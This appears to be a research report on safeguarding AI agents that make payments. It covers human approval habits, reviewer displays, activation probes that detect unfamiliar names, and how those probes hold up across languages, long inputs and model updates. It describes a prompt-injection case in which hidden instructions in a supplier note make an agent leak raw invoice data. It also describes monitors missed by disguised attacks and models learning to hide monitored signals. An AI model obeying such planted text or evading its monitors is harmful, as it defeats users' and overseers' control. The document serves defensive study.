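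Handing over to a person can repair the most, but people are already the slowest part of the process at companies that use many agents. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

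The timing of a stop also affects the outcome. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) modelled the time people spend confirming an agent's work, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the steps that followed. Placing confirmations within a task, where the model predicted they would save time, cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. These confirmations differ from the early interruptions that harmed Vasudev's agents, which only told the agent to think again. For an invoice, the agent could look up the supplier as soon as the name appears, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The gate would then impose a hard stop only just before the transfer.

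### How carefully do people check?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be fine. The study with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because the right answer to those commands was always to refuse, and few testers did.

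The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns. Still, people seem to engage more with an occasional proposal they can understand than with a stream of individual commands.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments; an agent that asks often could still make a high-stakes payment without asking.

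As people gain experience with an agent, they also approve less and interrupt more. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. This pattern suits a gate that lets the agent run most of the time.

But people don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance that set spending, sending, deleting and reading private data to "allow", "ask" or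 "never".

People who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people who reviewed each action individually. The rule writers' rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group. The conditions differed in several ways, so the smaller number of requests may not have caused the lower blocking rate.

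People may check an unfamiliarity alarm more carefully than a routine approval request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about agents' approval requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 63.6% said they look more closely when a request is unexpected. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are, and people will soon come to expect an alarm that is nearly always false.

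Experts may also defer to the agent's opinion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that favoured a randomly chosen option. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The agent's confident explanation of why an invoice is fine could sway a clerk in the same way.

### What the reviewer needs to see

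Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what information helps reviewers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

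Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
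| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts to the display. Also stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether the display gave only the facts or also stated the consequence.

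At these rates, the display could change how many mistakes reviewers stop in the earlier example, where the gate raised 80 real alarms and 90 false ones. With only a short description, reviewers would stop about 36 of the 80 mistakes and refuse 7 or 8 good payments. With the fullest display, they would stop about 61 mistakes and refuse 13 good payments, but they would spend roughly 48 more minutes reading. Reviewers in a real office would probably do worse, because the volunteers saw an unsafe request every other time and had good reason to stay alert.

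None of these studies tested an alarm about unfamiliarity, but they suggest that one should give the clerk specific facts to check, which a message like "Novelty score 0.92" does not. A more useful alarm for the Tarn Hollow invoice would read: "The agent wants to send €8,400 to an account that appears only on the attached invoice. The ledger shows no earlier payment to this supplier and no matching order. The agent has not checked the company register. The bank may not be able to recover the money."

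The software should take the amount and account from the tool call, because the agent's summary may be wrong. It should quote the manager's "please pay this today" word for word, so the clerk can see what the manager did and didn't authorise. It would be sensible to leave out the agent's recommendation, at least until the clerk has decided. Salerno and colleagues also advise making it clear whether an action can be undone.

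The unfamiliarity signal can't supply most of this, and a novelty score doesn't show which detail was unusual. For the midnight payment request, ordinary software would have to add that the finance director has never requested a payment at that hour and that the usual approval is missing.

Hossain and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from "violation" in their monitor, so missing evidence isn't treated as proof of either safety or wrongdoing. An unfamiliarity alarm nearly always means "unknown". If it labels every new supplier suspicious, the clerk will find that most are genuine and learn to ignore the alarm. The alarm should show the clerk which evidence is missing and where to look for it.

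## What keeps the signal reliable when models and tasks change?

The familiarity signal usually persists when the wording, language or model changes, but the probe that measures it often needs refitting. A probe is a fixed set of weights for one layer of one model. If a change shifts that layer's activations, the old weights can give wrong scores even though the model still represents known and unknown names differently.

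### New wording

In the first Polish study, Brzezinka trained a probe on one kind of entity and tested it on another. Among athletes, writers and musicians, the AUROC stayed between 0.985 and 0.998. Probes trained on cities sometimes did far worse on people, with AUROCs as low as 0.637 for athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 for musicians in the 11B model. But the wording of the questions changed along with the kind of entity, from "Czym jest" ("What is") for cities to "Kim jest" ("Who is") for people.

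Brzezinka therefore asked the models about cities and writers again with "Co wiesz o" ("What do you know about"), which suits both. A probe trained on writers then separated famous cities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.999 to 1.000 in all four models, so the different wording had caused the drop in that direction. A probe trained on cities scored 0.98 on writers in the smallest model but only about 0.82 in the two largest. Brzezinka suggests that activations for places vary less, so a probe trained on them learns a narrower distinction, but hasn't tested this.

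An office can avoid the problem by always asking the model the same question. Before a payment, it could run the model separately on "What do you know about Tarn Hollow Packaging?" and use the score from that run instead of one taken in the middle of an email. This takes an extra run and checks only the name. A gate that uses the score from the email itself needs training examples with many different wordings.

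### New languages

The second Polish study changed the question from Polish to English but left the Polish names unchanged. The probe kept at least 96% of its AUROC on names it had seen in training. On unseen names, it kept 98–100% in the Bielik models but only 74–93% in the two Gemma-4 models.

Because guessing already scores 0.5, a probe that keeps 74% of its score can lose more than half of its advantage over guessing. For example, a probe that scored 0.95 in its own language would fall to 0.70. Brzezinka also found that Gemma's signal was no stronger when both training and testing used English questions, so Gemma probably has less information about the Polish names, rather than difficulty with Polish questions.

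That experiment changed only a few words. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, translated whole questions into seven languages. Their probes detected questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", a different task from recognising names. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best.

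They also tested two repairs that leave both the model and the probe unchanged. Mean shifting moves each activation x in the new language by the difference between the two languages' averages:

x′ = x + (μ_old − μ_new).

Linear projection instead fits a matrix that maps the activations of translated questions onto those of the originals, and it closed most of the gap. Neither method requires labeled questions in the new language. Mean shifting is the more realistic choice for the company's new Portuguese branch because it needs only two averages, which the office could estimate by translating a few hundred old invoices. The matrix for this model has nearly 13 million entries, and Xiao and colleagues had about 64,000 training questions across the eight languages.

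Recognition itself may be more fragile in some languages, though the evidence is weak. In a small steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B, boosting the English features for Michael Jordan to twice their normal strength made basketball the model's top guess for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The same boost in Arabic broke the output, but it didn't for the Arabic features of the Eiffel Tower, and the Arabic test covered only three familiar names. The experiment also involved changing the signal rather than reading it.

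### New kinds of task

Probes that predict whether a model's answer is wrong have long had trouble with new tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Their probes read the activation at the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On three of the datasets, probes trained and tested on the same kind of question had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. But the probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than scores based on the model's output probabilities.

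One proposed remedy is to train probes on more varied data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets at once, tested them on tasks and subjects left out of training, and took the results as evidence that models have a shared representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, because its probes for different tasks had little in common and even a mixture of probes didn't transfer reliably.

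Both results could be right if varied training helps mainly with new tasks that resemble one of the training tasks. An office should therefore include the kinds of jobs it handles in the training data and treat any new kind as untested.

Familiarity may transfer more easily than correctness, as Brzezinka argues from the near-perfect results among athletes, writers and musicians. But the comparison favors familiarity, because moving from athletes to musicians is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to mathematics.

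### Long inputs

An office agent may read a year of correspondence before it pays an invoice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that longer input alone can make a probe fail. Their probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with an attack request placed before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

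The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack request score +5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.9993, compared with −1 without the attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a context of a million tokens, the rest can still outweigh the hundred from the attack.

Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging over only ten neighbouring tokens at a time and taking the highest average. In the example, that would be +5 however long the prompt was.

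| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, worst version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking a maximum can also fail, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce one high score. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers had set every threshold on short prompts, so separate thresholds for long ones might have prevented some of these errors.

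Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much. Passing the least certain 8% of prompts to a language model also lowered the overall error, although the error bars are wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini. Difficulties other than length remain. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

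A payment gate can avoid most of the averaging problem by reading activations only at the supplier's name and the payment call. But those activations also carry information from earlier in the prompt, so the office should test the gate on inputs of the same length as those its agents read in practice.

### Updates to the model

Companies often change a model after someone has trained a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again, producing 2,520 results in total.

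Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small sets of extra weights lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning combined with quantisation did so in 54%. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended up with an AUROC below 0.70.

A small drop in AUROC can also come with a larger drop in detection at the low false-alarm rates where a gate operates. Across all the updates, the high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

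The information was usually still there. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A repair without labels worked too. Duan ran the old and new versions of a model on the same prompts and fitted a matrix A so that

A x_new ≈ x_old.

The old probe then took A x_new as input. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard for a repair was fairly lenient, requiring a probe to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. The most fragile probe, the one for personal information, far exceeded that standard. The updates had lowered its AUROC from 0.855 by 0.13 to 0.15, and the repair brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861.

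The repair requires activations from the old model, so the office should record them on a fixed set of prompts before the developer withdraws that version. After fine-tuning, the office should refit either the probe or the matrix and then choose a new threshold, since the old one can be useless even if the probe still ranks cases well. A novelty score also needs new reference activations. If the developer replaces the model with an unrelated one, the office has to train a new probe from scratch.

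Duan tested only two fairly small models, and none of the four probes measured familiarity. The office can still copy the procedure by rerunning a fixed set of known, obscure and invented suppliers after every update.

### Keeping the score out of training

A model trained against its own monitor can learn to hide the signal the monitor reads. Developers should keep the gate's score out of the training objective. They should also avoid applying the same pressure indirectly, for example by fine-tuning only on runs the gate let through or choosing the model version that triggers it least. Training on whether payments later turned out to be mistakes doesn't create this pressure, as long as the score doesn't influence which payments count.

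None of the updates in Duan's experiments rewarded a lower monitor score, so the experiments don't test what happens when training does. Fine-tuning a model to remove personal information damaged the probe for personal information most, but safety training left the refusal-related probe fairly stable, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily disable a related probe.

### A test plan

Most published tests compare famous names with invented ones, which is easier than telling familiar cases from unfamiliar ones in office work. A better test would change one thing at a time.

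| Test cases | Comparison | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Firms founded after the model's training cutoff | Established firms with similar names | Higher unfamiliarity scores for the new firms |
| Obscure real firms | Invented firms with similar names | Similar scores, since the model knows little about either |
| Private names that the prompt explains | The same names with irrelevant text of equal length | Lower scores when the prompt contains the relevant facts |
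| Familiar names in the wrong role | The same names in their usual role | How many of these mistakes the gate misses |
| Tools left out of the probe's training | Tools included in it | Similar detection and false-alarm rates |

Firms founded after the model's training cutoff are useful test cases because their names are real but the model can't have learned about them. If a probe gives high unfamiliarity scores to invented names but not to these firms, it may be responding to spelling. A company register would supply plenty of names. Brzezinka lists names from after the cutoff among the tests still missing from the Polish studies.

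The office should also test private names with an explanation taken from a forged invoice. If the score also drops in that test, the gate can't safely treat a drop as a reason to pay.

An electricity company sending a bill for cardboard boxes is an example of a familiar name in the wrong role. A gate based on names will probably miss most such cases, and the test would show how many the other checks have to catch.

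Gao's audit shows why the office should report results separately for each tool. In the test with hidden instructions, every correct alarm at the 5% setting came from tasks involving Slack. The text-only monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks but 2.7% overall. An average across tools can make a gate look useful when it works with only one, and can hide where the interruptions occur.

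The office should choose the layer, the wording and the threshold before it looks at the test results, and use the test set only once. It should also keep each supplier entirely in either the training set or the test set. Overlap is easy to miss. In the refusal test that Gao used, 207 of the 969 distinct requests had also appeared in the official training data. Removing them only lowered detection at the 5% setting from 72% to 71%, but overlap could inflate the results much more for a familiarity probe trained on a few hundred suppliers, because it would have seen the same names before. Each group also needs enough harmless cases to set its own threshold.

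### Combining signals that fail differently

No probe can find evidence that the model never received. For a fixed model, the same text produces the same activations, apart from rounding. If O is the text the model has read, A an activation and Y whether the payment is a mistake, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Once we know the text, the activation adds no information about the mistake. Gao points out that a probe can still be useful because it may extract the relevant information more easily than another reader of the text would. But if a genuine invoice and a forgery had the same text, every activation score would be the same for both. Sampling more answers wouldn't help either, because they would all depend on that text. A ledger or company register can help because it adds information that isn't in the text.

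The best signals to combine therefore have different sources. Familiarity depends on what the model learned in training, while agreement among sampled answers depends on how stable the proposed action is. In the first Polish study, semantic entropy was better than dispersion at finding wrong answers but worse at separating famous athletes from invented ones, where its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83. Brzezinka suggests using both, though the study didn't test them together.

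Suppose a familiarity check misses 40% of mistakes, an answer-consistency check also misses 40%, and a database lookup misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 4.8% of mistakes get past all three. If the checks tend to miss the same mistakes, as many as 30% could. Using more checks can also cause more false alarms. If any of the three can stop a payment and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, together they could stop up to 15% of good payments.

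Adding a signal doesn't always help. In Gao's hidden-instruction task, adding activations to the text-based monitor changed its AUROC on development data from 0.902 to 0.888, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Each of the three signals should be able to trigger a deferral on its own, because averaging them into one score could let a famous name offset a wrong account number. An account number that doesn't match the ledger should stop the payment whatever the other scores are. The agent should defer on the Tarn Hollow invoice even if all ten drafts agree, because the name is unfamiliar and the ledger has no entry for it.

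### When no threshold is supported

Gao's web-task monitor had too few harmless cases to calibrate its threshold, so the procedure set the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly refused to count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success. In a payment gate, the same setting would let every payment through.

By default, the gate should defer every guarded action that involves a model version, language or tool for which the office has no supported threshold. Software can enforce this by storing the model version and tested categories with each threshold and treating anything that doesn't match as unsupported.

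This needn't last long where payments are frequent. When the Portuguese branch opens, a clerk would review all its payments, and the sound ones would become calibration cases. At 20 payments a week, all to different suppliers, the office would have the 59 cases it needs for a 5% false-alarm limit in about three weeks. It would still have to test the gate on known or simulated mistakes to check that it catches enough of them. Even then, the clerk would continue to review the largest payments.
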